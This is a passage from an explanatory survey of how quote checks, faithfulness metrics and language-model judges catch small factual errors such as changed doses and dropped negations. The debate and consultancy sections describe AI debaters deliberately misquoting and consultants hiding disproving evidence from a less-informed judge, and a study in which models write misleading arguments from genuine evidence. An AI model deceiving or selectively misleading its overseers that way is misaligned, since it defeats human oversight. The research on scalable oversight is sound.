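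QUIP also doesn't require the strings to come from the same article. If a sentence joins the beginning of one Wikipedia sentence to the end of another, only the 24 strings that cross the join fail to match. A long enough answer could therefore score well even though no article supports what it says.

### Quotes for a judge who cannot read the source

Some systems need exact quotes because whoever evaluates the answer can't see the source. This happens in experiments on *debate*, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less decides between them. Researchers simulate the gap in knowledge by giving a document to the debaters but not to the judge.

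In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The debaters could mark passages of their arguments as quotes. A program labelled a marked passage as verified if it directly matched part of the story, and as unverified otherwise. The judge saw these labels and was told to trust only verified quotes. The program checked only the marked passages, so a debater's paraphrase of the story was just an argument that the opponent could dispute.

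The judges did much better with a debate than without help. The study also tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge can question it.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A tolerant match would be dangerous here. Suppose the hidden document is the committee's minutes, and a debater misquotes the dose in them as 75 mg. A fuzzy match with a threshold of 0.95 would label the quote as verified, and the judge would have no way to discover the mistake. In a debate, the opponent might quote the correct sentence, but the judge would then have two verified quotes that contradict each other. In consultancy, there is no opponent to object. The debater is also trying to win, so the misquotes that a tolerant match accepts might be deliberate.

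**A strict match does little harm in this setting, because the debater has a clean copy of the text and can quote it correctly in the next round.** By the earlier formula, a false accept does much more harm than a false reject, so even a small chance of alteration justifies withholding the label. The results are consistent with this. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong decisions by human judges and found that unverified quotes from the side arguing for the correct answer contributed to none of those in debates and only 3% of those in consultancy.

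Poorly chosen quotes caused far more trouble than inaccurate ones. In 67% of the wrong debate decisions, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 74% of the wrong consultancy decisions, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Those consultants often quoted passages that seemed to help their case and avoided the ones that would have disproved it, which they could do even when every quote was accurate.

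In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments on nine sets of questions. For three of them, the judge couldn't see the source article but had a tool to check whether a quoted passage was in it. Debate worked better than having the judge answer without the article, but not better than letting the judge read it. So verified quotes help when the judge can't read the source, but they don't fully replace reading it.

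### How accurate quotes can mislead

A quote can match the source word for word and still mislead because of what the writer left out. For example, a report could accurately quote a committee's refusal to approve a dose before 12 March but omit the next sentence, in which the committee approves it from 15 March. A reader would conclude that the drug was unavailable. An ellipsis can also mislead if it removes a condition such as "in patients with normal kidney function".

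In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such arguments turn a judge's correct decision into a wrong one. The judges were models that had to decide whether a YouTube video was promoting a scam. For each of 1,324 test videos, GPT-5.5 wrote arguments for the wrong answer, using only genuine evidence from the video. A program checked that the quotations and references to video frames were real.

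The proportion was 57.6% for GLM-4.1V, a small open model, 4.7% for GPT-6.1-sol and 0.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Also showing GLM-4.1V the opposing side's argument and both sides' rebuttals reduced its figure to 10.5%. The extra arguments didn't help Claude Opus 5.5, whose figure rose slightly to 1.6%.

These judges also had the video's title, description, transcript and 12 of its frames, so they could look for the missing context. A judge who sees only the quotes can't do this and might be misled more often. On the other hand, the researchers used a small model to select the argument most likely to mislead for each video, which may have made the arguments more effective against small models than against large ones. The low figures for the strongest models suggest that a good judge with access to the source can resist selective quotation, but they don't measure how reliably such a judge notices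 a changed number or a missing negation.

### False claims outside the quotation marks

Most sentences that cite a source don't quote it, so a quote check skips them. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how faithfully such sentences reflect the pages they cite in *Verified Misguidance*. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask specialists for advice. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini rate each citing sentence against its page on a five-level scale.

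Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% fell in the two lowest levels, which the paper counts as failures of fidelity. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst of the ten models. All these citations led to real pages, so a program that only tests whether a link works would have accepted them. Most sentences were either fully supported or fully fabricated.

By comparison, only 1.7% of the clinical claims with a genuine quote had no support from it. The quotes are not the only possible reason for the difference. The clinical models worked from a few relevant guideline sections, while the web models had to find their own sources, and the two studies graded support differently. The clinical figure also excludes every claim without a genuine quote, which probably removes many of the worst claims.

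The web figures are uncertain, partly because Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds, because forums often blocked the download and are more likely to be poor sources. That argument works better for the quality of the sources than for whether a model described them faithfully. Some pages may also have changed after the model read them, or lost text during extraction, which would make a faithful sentence look fabricated.

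The study also found that 27.1% of citations were to a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The models that described their sources most faithfully were not the best at choosing them. GPT-5 had a high rate of unfaithful sentences (42.3%), but only 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable sources, compared with 30.1% for the Claude Haiku model. Requiring exact quotes might help with fidelity, but an exact quote can still come from an unsuitable source.

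A rule that applies only to quotations is also easy to avoid by removing the quotation marks, as the lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* did. The day after he filed the corrected brief, he wrote to the court that the cited decisions were real and supported his arguments. In her order of July 2026, Will required him to explain why he had kept the false statements of law and to say whether he had personally reviewed the decisions before filing the correction. According to the Bureau of AI, the court found in November that he had shown a lack of care by failing to verify the brief.

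A developer can close this gap by checking claims instead of quotes. In the clinical study, a claim without a quote counts as a failure, so removing the quote would make the result worse. Under the same rule, the brief's sentence about fiduciaries would have needed a passage from *Perconti*, the decision it cited. The lawyer could still have attached a genuine but irrelevant passage, so somebody also has to judge whether the quote supports the claim.

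## Do summary and grounding scores notice small changes of fact?

Quotation checks can't judge a summary that paraphrases its source, so developers often score how well the two agree. They can base this score on shared words, similar meaning, entailment, or whether both texts give the same answers to questions. These methods vary in how well they handle rewording, and many produce scores that barely change when one number is wrong or a "not" is missing.

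### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. The reference is usually a summary written by a person, but a faithfulness check can use the source itself. *Precision* is the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. The F-score combines them:

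F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts single words. The committee sentence with a 75 mg dose shares 12 of its 13 words with the source, so its precision, recall and F-score are all 12/13, or 0.92. The version without "not" has 12 words, all in the source, so its precision is 1, its recall is 12/13 and its F-score is 0.96. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, so one wrong word in the middle of a sentence changes two pairs.

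| Variant | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation ("not" dropped) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Dose (75 for 15) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Date (21 for 12) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Scan (harmless) | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The false versions score even higher if the reference is the whole document. A summary leaves out most of its source, so recall is low even for a good one, and a check normally relies on precision. The version without "not" then gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score, and the version with the wrong dose does too if 75 appears anywhere in the minutes.

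Changing the strength of a claim also has little effect on scores. *MindCopilot* (2026) notes that scores from ROUGE and BLEU, a similar measure from machine translation, barely change when "competitive" becomes "state-of-the-art" in a scientific claim.

### Comparing embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*, which treats two lists a and b as arrows and measures how closely their directions agree:

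cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if their vectors point the same way. Embeddings can match "doctor" with "physician", which ROUGE can't do. But a sentence and its negation have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their embeddings are often very close.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grants. In one, additional funding "may be available", and in the other, it "may very well be available". The two have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

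Embedding similarity can stay high when a negation reverses the meaning of a short medical phrase. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" in three embedding models. The model that gave 0.96 gave only 0.92 to "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer", which mean the same thing. The models don't always miss a negation, since one of them gave only 0.56 to "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes".

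Part of the problem may be how researchers write their tests. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people negate a sentence by adding a word, but restate it by replacing many. The altered texts in a test therefore tend to share more words with the original than the faithful ones do. The paper measured the effect with the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores better than a randomly chosen altered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a small set with eight examples of each kind, the AUC for cosine similarity was 0, which means every altered text scored higher than every faithful one.

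Such a test can't show whether embeddings represent negation at all. Although unfair, it is reasonably realistic for checking summaries, because a faithful summary may reword the source thoroughly while a false one may change only a single word.

BERTScore compares embeddings word by word instead of using one embedding for the whole text. It matches each word or piece of a word in one text with the most similar one in the other, and does this in both directions. It then averages the similarities for each direction and combines the two averages with the F-score formula. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes how a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tested the measure in *BERTScore* on translations and image captions, where it agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures did.

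With this partial credit, a wrong number can lower the score less than it does under ROUGE. If "15" and "75" have a similarity of 0.9 and the other 12 words match perfectly, the version with the wrong dose scores 12.9/13, or 0.99, compared with 0.92 on ROUGE-1.

### Entailment and questions

An entailment model estimates the probability that a claim follows from a passage. In principle, a single "not" can move this estimate from near 1 to near 0, however many words the two texts share.

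Some recent grounding scores are highly sensitive to small changes of fact. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that scores whether each sentence of a radiology report is supported, on sentences with planted errors. Its AUC was 0.977 for false negations and 0.984 for changed locations, such as "left" for "right". Added typing errors had little effect on the score, as they should in a faithfulness check, with an AUC of 0.562. An ordinary entailment model did almost as well on the factual errors, with an AUC of 0.961 compared with Jev's 0.968.

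Many entailment models can't read a long document in one go, so a program has to choose what to show them. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used the following procedure with AlignScore, a widely used model trained on several tasks including entailment, and with other metrics:

- Split the summary into sentences.
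- For each one, use embeddings to find the most similar sentences in the source, and add the neighbouring sentences to form snippets.
- Score the summary sentence against each snippet and keep the highest score.
- Average these scores over all the sentences in the summary.

Keeping the highest score makes sense because only one passage has to support a claim. But the highest-scoring passage may be about a different decision, as can happen in a search for the closest string, and this can lead to a false accept.

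Question-answering metrics such as QAFactEval generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and compare the answers. For the wrong-dose version, a program might generate a question about which dose the committee did not approve. The summary gives 75 mg and the source gives 15 mg, so the score should fall, by an amount that depends on how the program compares the answers. If it counts shared words, "75 mg" and "15 mg" still match by half. A missing "not" may be harder to detect, because questions about the dose and the date have the same answers in both versions. The program would have to generate a question about whether the committee approved the dose.

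### One false sentence in ten

Averaging over sentences can hide an error that the model detected. Suppose a summary has ten sentences. Nine are faithful and score 0.95 each, but the tenth gives the wrong dose and scores 0.05. The average is 0.86, so a check with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the summary despite the low score for the wrong dose.

As with edit distance, one error counts for less in a longer text. Adding true sentences unrelated to the error can even raise a summary's average. When Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o insert an unrelated sentence from the source into summaries of legal judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.52 to 0.58. The average from MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, fell from 0.84 to 0.78.

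An alternative is to use the lowest sentence score, which is 0.05 in the example, but this causes more false rejects. If a model wrongly flags 5% of faithful sentences, and its mistakes are independent, this rule rejects 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of entirely faithful ten-sentence summaries. Showing the reader the flagged sentence instead of rejecting the summary avoids most of this problem.

### Training on artificial errors

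In 2019, researchers at Salesforce tried to teach a model about small errors directly. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, observed that summarisers of the time mostly got names, numbers and pronouns wrong. Hand-labelled examples were expensive, so they took sentences from news articles and used simple rules to damage them. The rules did the following:

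- replaced a name or number with another from the same article, for instance $12.6 million with $3.45 million;
- exchanged one pronoun for another;
- added a "not" to a positive sentence or removed it from a negative one.

The examples of harmless rewording came from translating sentences into another language and back. The training set had about a million examples, roughly half of them false. The resulting model, FactCC, takes a whole article and one summary sentence and estimates how likely the sentence is to be consistent with the article. This estimate can serve as a score.

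Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summaries. With both classes weighted equally, its accuracy was 74%, compared with about 52% for models trained on existing entailment or fact-checking data. In a separate test that paired correct sentences with incorrect ones, FactCC scored the incorrect one higher 30% of the time. Most of the errors the researchers found in a manual review involved common sense, which simple rules can't easily imitate.

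FactCC's training could also have taught it to overlook a missing "not". To prepare the model for clumsy writing, the program randomly repeated or deleted words in the training examples without changing their labels. If it deleted a "not" from a sentence labeled consistent, the reversed sentence kept that label.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) points out that this kind of training makes a broader assumption, that artificial errors produce useful examples of false summaries. Later results suggest that this assumption is only partly true. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to judge faithfulness using two kinds of artificial error. Putting errors directly into summary sentences raised its accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Rewriting the document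 to contradict the original, then summarising the rewritten version, raised it by 10.6 points. Part of the gap arose because the small model was bad at inserting errors. When a larger model inserted them, the gain was 9.6 points.

### Minimal pairs

A real summary can contain several errors, which makes it hard to tell which ones a metric detects. Researchers therefore began adding known errors to otherwise unchanged summaries. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), GO FIGURE (2021) measured whether a metric's score changed with the number of errors inserted.

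For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid people to introduce one mistake into a news summary with the smallest possible edit, such as changing the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million. This produced 889 *minimal pairs*, each with an original and an altered summary. For 693 of the pairs, the instructions specified the type of error.

The study measured how often the altered summary scored lower than its original and how well the score separated altered summaries from originals across different articles. The table gives both results for the 693 pairs.

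| Metric | What it uses | Altered summary scored lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability that a summarising model would write the summary | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 84.0% | 0.72 |
| BERTScore | Word embeddings | 81.4% | 0.55 |
| SummaC | Entailment | 68.4% | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-2 | Word pairs | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| FactCC | Training on artificial errors | 59.5% | 0.57 |

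BERTScore fell in 81% of the pairs, so it usually registered the error. Yet its AUC of 0.55 is barely better than guessing. One small error lowers the score only slightly, whereas scores differ much more from one article to the next. **A real checker sees only one version of a summary, so it can't tell a small drop from a summary that would have scored low anyway.**

Ma and colleagues also found that most metrics did worse when the wrong detail came from elsewhere in the article. The $250 million is one such detail, since the article mentions 250 kilograms of cocaine. ROUGE-2 fell in 78% of the pairs where the wrong detail was new, but in only 57% of those where it came from the article. FactCC's low score is more surprising, since its training included this kind of swap. It scored the altered summary lower in only 48% of the 196 pairs for which people could introduce any error they liked.

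QAFactEval separated the two groups best. Among errors that used details from the article, its AUC was 0.78 for wrong names and quantities, 0.71 for wrong times and places, and 0.67 for wrong predicates, which would include a missing "not".

These metrics date from 2022 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but they can still miss changed numbers. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) planted errors in answers about meetings, and its grounding score caught 94.8% of reversed claims but only 78.6% of changed numbers.

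### Catching the errors by flagging everything

If a metric's scores for faithful and false texts overlap, a developer can still catch nearly all errors by setting a very strict threshold. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how many faithful texts such a check would flag. He used *conformal prediction*, a method that sets the threshold from a set of known hallucinations so that about 95% of new ones should be flagged. His detector averaged three scores, based on embeddings, entailment and the similarity of individual words.

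Sinha's "false positive" is a faithful text that the check flags, which makes it a false reject.

| Test set | Where the errors came from | Hallucinations flagged | Faithful texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

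A check that flagged 95% of texts at random would also flag 95% of the faithful ones. The detector was therefore useless on HaluEval and only slightly better than chance on RAGTruth. Sinha also tried a more lenient threshold, meant to catch only 80% of HaluEval's hallucinations, but the detector still flagged 90% of the faithful answers.

The perfect result on Natural Questions is weak evidence that a detector notices small changes. The artificial errors were answers to different questions on the same broad topic, so they were much further from the source than a sentence with one wrong digit. Testing a detector only on swapped answers would badly mislead a developer about how it would perform in use.

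The figures for real hallucinations are imprecise because they rest on few faithful texts. The RAGTruth rate comes from 65 faithful texts and has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. In WikiBio, 92% of the 238 texts contained hallucinations, which leaves about 19 faithful ones.

Sinha concludes that measures of semantic similarity are fundamentally unable to detect plausible errors. His results support this better for embeddings than for entailment. Cosine similarity alone flagged every faithful HaluEval answer, even with a large commercial embedding model. A calibrated combination of two entailment models flagged 57%, which is far too many for most uses but clearly better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, flagged 7% but caught 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of faithful answers at that catch rate.

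### Scores that fall when the facts stay the same

Mujahid and colleagues also looked for false rejects, by rewriting summaries in ways meant to preserve their facts. The summaries covered science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, for instance by paraphrasing it, shortening it or using "logically equivalent" negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". A good metric should give the rewritten summary about the same score as the original. The table shows average scores for the legal summaries.

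| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The paraphrases give the clearest evidence of a fault. AlignScore's average fell from 0.52 for the original legal summaries to 0.38 for the paraphrases, although a separate entailment model found that only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences contradicted the originals. A threshold of 0.45 would accept the average original but reject the average paraphrase.

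The large drops after negation are harder to interpret, because many of the rewrites were probably not equivalent. The same entailment model marked 56% of the negated legal sentences as contradictions. Mujahid and colleagues say this doesn't prove the summaries are wrong, since a sentence can look contradictory by itself and still fit the meaning of the whole. But the rewrite in their own published example changes the facts, because it states that certain neural networks do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics when the original states that they do.

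MiniCheck's drop could therefore be largely correct. If 56% of the sentences had become false and scored 0, and the rest had kept their average of 0.84, the new average would be 0.37, close to the measured 0.40. In that case, the metrics that barely moved are the worrying ones. On the science-fiction summaries, the entailment model marked 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, but AlignScore's average rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20. Only a human check of the rewrites could show which metrics were right.

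Scores also depend on how much of the source the program gives the model at once. AlignScore gave the original legal summaries an average of 0.36 when it received one source sentence at a time, and 0.64 when it also received the two sentences on each side. A threshold that works for one kind of document or snippet length may therefore fail for another.

### Do the human labels register small errors?

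Researchers usually choose between metrics by comparing them with human labels. This works for small errors only if the annotators noticed those errors. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators follow this rule or accept a summary when most of it is right.

Five language models judged each sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. The human label for each whole summary was then correlated with both the lowest sentence judgement, which follows the strict rule, and the average. In two of the collections, the average correlated better for all five models. On HaluEval, for example, the largest model's correlation was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the lowest judgement. In the other two collections, the average correlated better for only three of the five models.

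A weakness of the comparison is that one mistaken judgement can change the minimum completely but moves the average only slightly. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes their method could tolerate and found that all five models stayed below that limit. They also had an annotator review 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and the annotator confirmed 61 as unfaithful. Such disagreements affected between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection.

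A metric that catches a wrong dose in the tenth sentence can therefore score lower because it disagrees with an annotator who missed the error. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) explain in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* that annotators for FRANK, another widely used collection, labelled each sentence, and that a summary's score is the average of those labels. If one sentence in ten is false, the summary's error score is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a metric that rejects the whole summary looks too harsh.

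QAFactEval correlated at 0.65 with FRANK's scores for one set of news summaries, compared with 0.49 for FactCC, 0.36 for BERTScore and 0.19 for ROUGE-2. On a second set, of one-sentence news summaries, QAFactEval fell to 0.31 and FactCC to 0.07. Minimal pairs are a better guide to small errors, because researchers know which words changed and don't have to rely on an annotator to notice.

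## Do fact-checking models and language-model judges catch a changed number or negation?

A fact-checking model, or *verifier*, classifies a claim as supported or unsupported by the given evidence. Developers can train a model for this, as with the entailment scores, or prompt a general language model to act as a judge. In recent tests, strong judges caught about nine in ten replaced numbers, but they also rejected about a quarter of the true claims. They did much worse when the evidence was on the right topic but didn't contain the cited point.

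### Pairs of sentences from Wikipedia

VitaminC, a dataset that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay published in 2021, tests whether fact-checking models detect small changes in evidence. It pairs each claim with two versions of the same Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an editor changed a fact. For the claim that a film grossed more than $25 million, one version might give $25.3 million, which supports the claim, and the other $24.9 million, which contradicts it.

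A verifier that ignores the number gives the same answer for both items in a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy would be 50%, but its *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs for which both answers are right, would be zero. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, report that VitaminC has 488,904 combinations of claim and evidence. About two thirds come from real Wikipedia edits, and about 47% of those edits change a number.

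### Six ways to change a number

Unlike VitaminC, which changes the evidence, *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) changes the claim and keeps the evidence. It uses 260 true and 604 false claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real-world claims about numbers with evidence from fact-checking sites. Aarnes and Setty removed the fact-checkers' summaries so that a model had to reach a verdict from the evidence alone. They then changed the numbers in the true claims in six ways and asked language models whether each claim was true or false.

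Their 2026 study repeated the test with newer models and a slightly different selection of claims. The table shows how often two OpenAI models rejected the altered claims when the prompt contained no examples.

| Change to a true claim | Example | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rounded number | "50 years" to "about 5 years" | 94% | 93% |
| Range that excludes the number | "30 million" to "10–15 million" | 92% | 93% |
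| Random number of the same length | "12 points" to "47 points" | 89% | 90% |
| Wrong number in words | "3.5%" to "thirty-five percent" | 86% | 86% |
| Flipped sign | "5%" to "-5%" | 33% | 39% |
| Masked number | "3.5%" to "####" | 20% | 17% |

These percentages overstate how often the models detect a change, because GPT-5 accepted only 76% of the unaltered true claims and GPT-5.4 Pro only 78%. They would therefore reject about a quarter of the altered claims even without noticing the change. If GPT-5 would have rejected the same 24% of claims anyway, it caught about 86% of the random numbers in the remaining claims, but only about 12% of the flipped signs. It rejected masked claims slightly less often than unaltered ones, so there is no sign that masking made it more likely to reject a claim.

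However, masking a number is different from changing it. A claim that unemployment fell to "####" gives no figure, so it is neither true nor false, but the models had to label it as one or the other. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of two models and found that the models often filled in the missing number from the evidence. That would be a fault if they were checking whether a claim is complete, but it is weak evidence of whether they would notice 75 mg in place of 15 mg.

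The result for flipped signs is also hard to interpret. The first study tested only 51 such claims, and GPT-5 rejected 17 of them, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The models often treated the minus sign as a misplaced hyphen. That is sensible if a claim says unemployment fell to -4%, since unemployment can't be negative, but it is a serious error if a claim says the economy grew by -4% when it grew by 4%.

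GPT-5.4 Pro's average rises from 74% to about 87% without the masked claims, and to about 90% without the flipped signs as well. **So a strong judge catches most changed numbers, but it misses about one in ten and rejects about one in five true claims.** Some of the false rejections may be due to the test material, since the evidence has a median length of more than 500 words and a claim can contain several details besides the number. Checking a short quotation against its source sentence should be easier.

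Small differences are harder to catch than large ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, classified 88% of claims correctly when the altered number was within 10% of the original, compared with 97% when it differed by more than 100%. These figures also include claims that were false from the start. In one case from *NumPert*, a model described the difference between $330,000 in the claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor. A language-model judge therefore also allows some error, but nobody has set or recorded how much.

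The prompt can change that allowance. When Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims to the prompt, a model treated the $330,000 as a significant mismatch. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode rejected 88% of claims with flipped signs, up from 59%. But it also accepted fewer unaltered true claims, 63% instead of 72%, much as a stricter threshold would have increased false rejects.

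### Training on altered claims

The 2026 study also trained Qwen3-8B on QuanTemp claims altered in different ways. Three of the six kinds of change have a harmless version. For instance, a claim still matches the evidence if 3.5% becomes "three point five percent", 50 years becomes "about 50 years", or a number becomes a range that includes it. The table shows how the model handled true claims, their altered versions and their harmless rewrites.

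| Model and training | Unaltered true claims accepted | Altered claims rejected | Harmless rewrites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no extra training | 78% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, unaltered claims only | 96% | 9% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, random numbers added | 95% | 81% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, all six changes added | 93% | 98% | 91% |

Training on unaltered claims made the model far worse at catching changed numbers. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the model was right about 96% of the unaltered true claims and 97% of the unaltered false ones. Aarnes and Setty explain that its training data contained no plausible claims whose numbers contradicted the evidence. The model could therefore learn to recognise claims that sounded true without comparing their numbers with the evidence.

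Adding only random numbers to the training claims caused the opposite problem, making the model often reject numbers just because they looked different from those in the evidence. It accepted only 18% of true claims in which a range replaced the exact figure, such as "25–35 million" for 30 million. A developer who wants a model to catch wrong numbers therefore also has to train it on harmless variations.

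The model trained on all six changes had an advantage over GPT-5.4 Pro because its training data included the same kinds of alteration in claims from the same collection, along with the convention that a masked number makes a claim false. Without the masked numbers and flipped signs, it rejected about 97% of the altered claims and GPT-5.4 Pro about 90%, which narrows the gap from 24 percentage points to seven. The small model, which can run on a single computer, still caught more errors and accepted more true claims.

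The training helped with Spanish claims, but not with VitaminC. Aarnes and Setty selected 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which a number in the evidence determined the answer. The model trained on all six changes got both answers right for only 54% of these pairs, compared with 84% before any training. For example, it accepted $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million". It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough to catch the changes it had been trained on, but it had not learned to check which was larger.

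In effect, the model had learned to match numbers only approximately. Training it on VitaminC as well raised its pair accuracy to 97% and kept its accuracy on the QuanTemp claims at 98%. A model that scores high on altered claims can therefore handle those alterations but may not be able to compare numbers in general. Aarnes and Setty did not test unit conversions or date calculations. They also did not design their changes to fool a particular verifier, as an attacker would.

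### Adding a "not"

Negation can cause false rejects as well as false accepts. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, took answers, summaries and other texts from existing tests of hallucination detection and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each. This made faithful texts false and false texts faithful. After GPT-4o checked the results, they kept 1,950 texts and reviewed them by hand.

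The study tested four small open models. For the largest group of texts, half of the 1,200 negated versions were false and half were faithful.

| Model | False texts flagged (of 600) | Faithful texts accepted (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 578 | 39 |
| Llama-2-7B | 504 | 78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 467 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 422 | 186 |

Mistral-7B caught 96% of the false texts, but only because it flagged almost everything with a "not" in it. Llama-3-8B was more balanced, but its overall accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. On the same texts without the added "not", its accuracy was 74%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently help.

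Some of the false rejects may be defensible. If an invented answer says that a musician is a chef, adding "not" makes it true, but the source may not state that he isn't a chef, so a strict judge could reasonably call the new sentence unsupported. The committee's minutes are a simpler case because they record the refusal directly.

The study doesn't show how often a judge would miss a dropped "not", because it only added the word. It also tested models with eight billion parameters or fewer, all much weaker than the best judges. Other systems, such as the grounding score in *Evaluation-as-Search*, do better with reversed claims. Given the results from the four small models, a developer should test a judge on faithful sentences containing "not" before relying on its flags.

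### Claims that become a little too strong

Changing the strength or scope of a scientific claim can make it false, even if its numbers stay the same and no "not" is added. For example, if a study finds that a method may improve flood forecasts in one river basin, saying that it improves them in all basins overstates the finding. Dropping "may" makes the claim stronger, and extending it to all basins widens its scope.

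Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judges notice edits that change a sentence's meaning. They also measured how often a judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, such as a change of word order. Both measurements are needed because a judge that always gave the same verdict would get a perfect score on the second while missing every change in meaning. Three people reviewed the edits without knowing which sentence in each pair was the original, and the researchers kept those that a majority judged to have the intended effect. This left 246 edits that changed the meaning and 96 that did not.

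Each judge graded the sentences, and the researchers chose a cut-off that turned grades into verdicts. They set it so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The table shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over seven judges.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 45% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | 45% |
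| Removal of a condition | 38% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 36% |
| Wider population | 30% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | 24% |
| Removal of a hedge, such as "may" | 21% |
| Harmless change of word order | 8% |
| Harmless change of style | 5% |
| Harmless change of format | 3% |

On average, the judges changed their verdict on 32% of the meaning-changing edits and 5.5% of the harmless ones. So they responded to meaning, but they missed about two thirds of the meaning-changing edits. A different cut-off would catch more of these edits but also change the verdict on more harmless ones.

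The seven judges differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56% of the meaning-changing edits and Llama 4 Scout on only 9%. All seven were small or inexpensive models, so the results apply more to the cheap judges that developers often use for large numbers of checks than to the strongest models.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the weaker judges, detected only 14% of the edits that made a claim stronger. It also judged the clinical answers in *Verifiable by Construction*, so it may have missed some claims there that made a recommendation stronger. It probably didn't miss many, because the researchers who reviewed a sample agreed with every "fully supported" verdict in it. Comparing a claim with a short quote may be easier than grading a sentence for overstatement.

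### The right case but the wrong page

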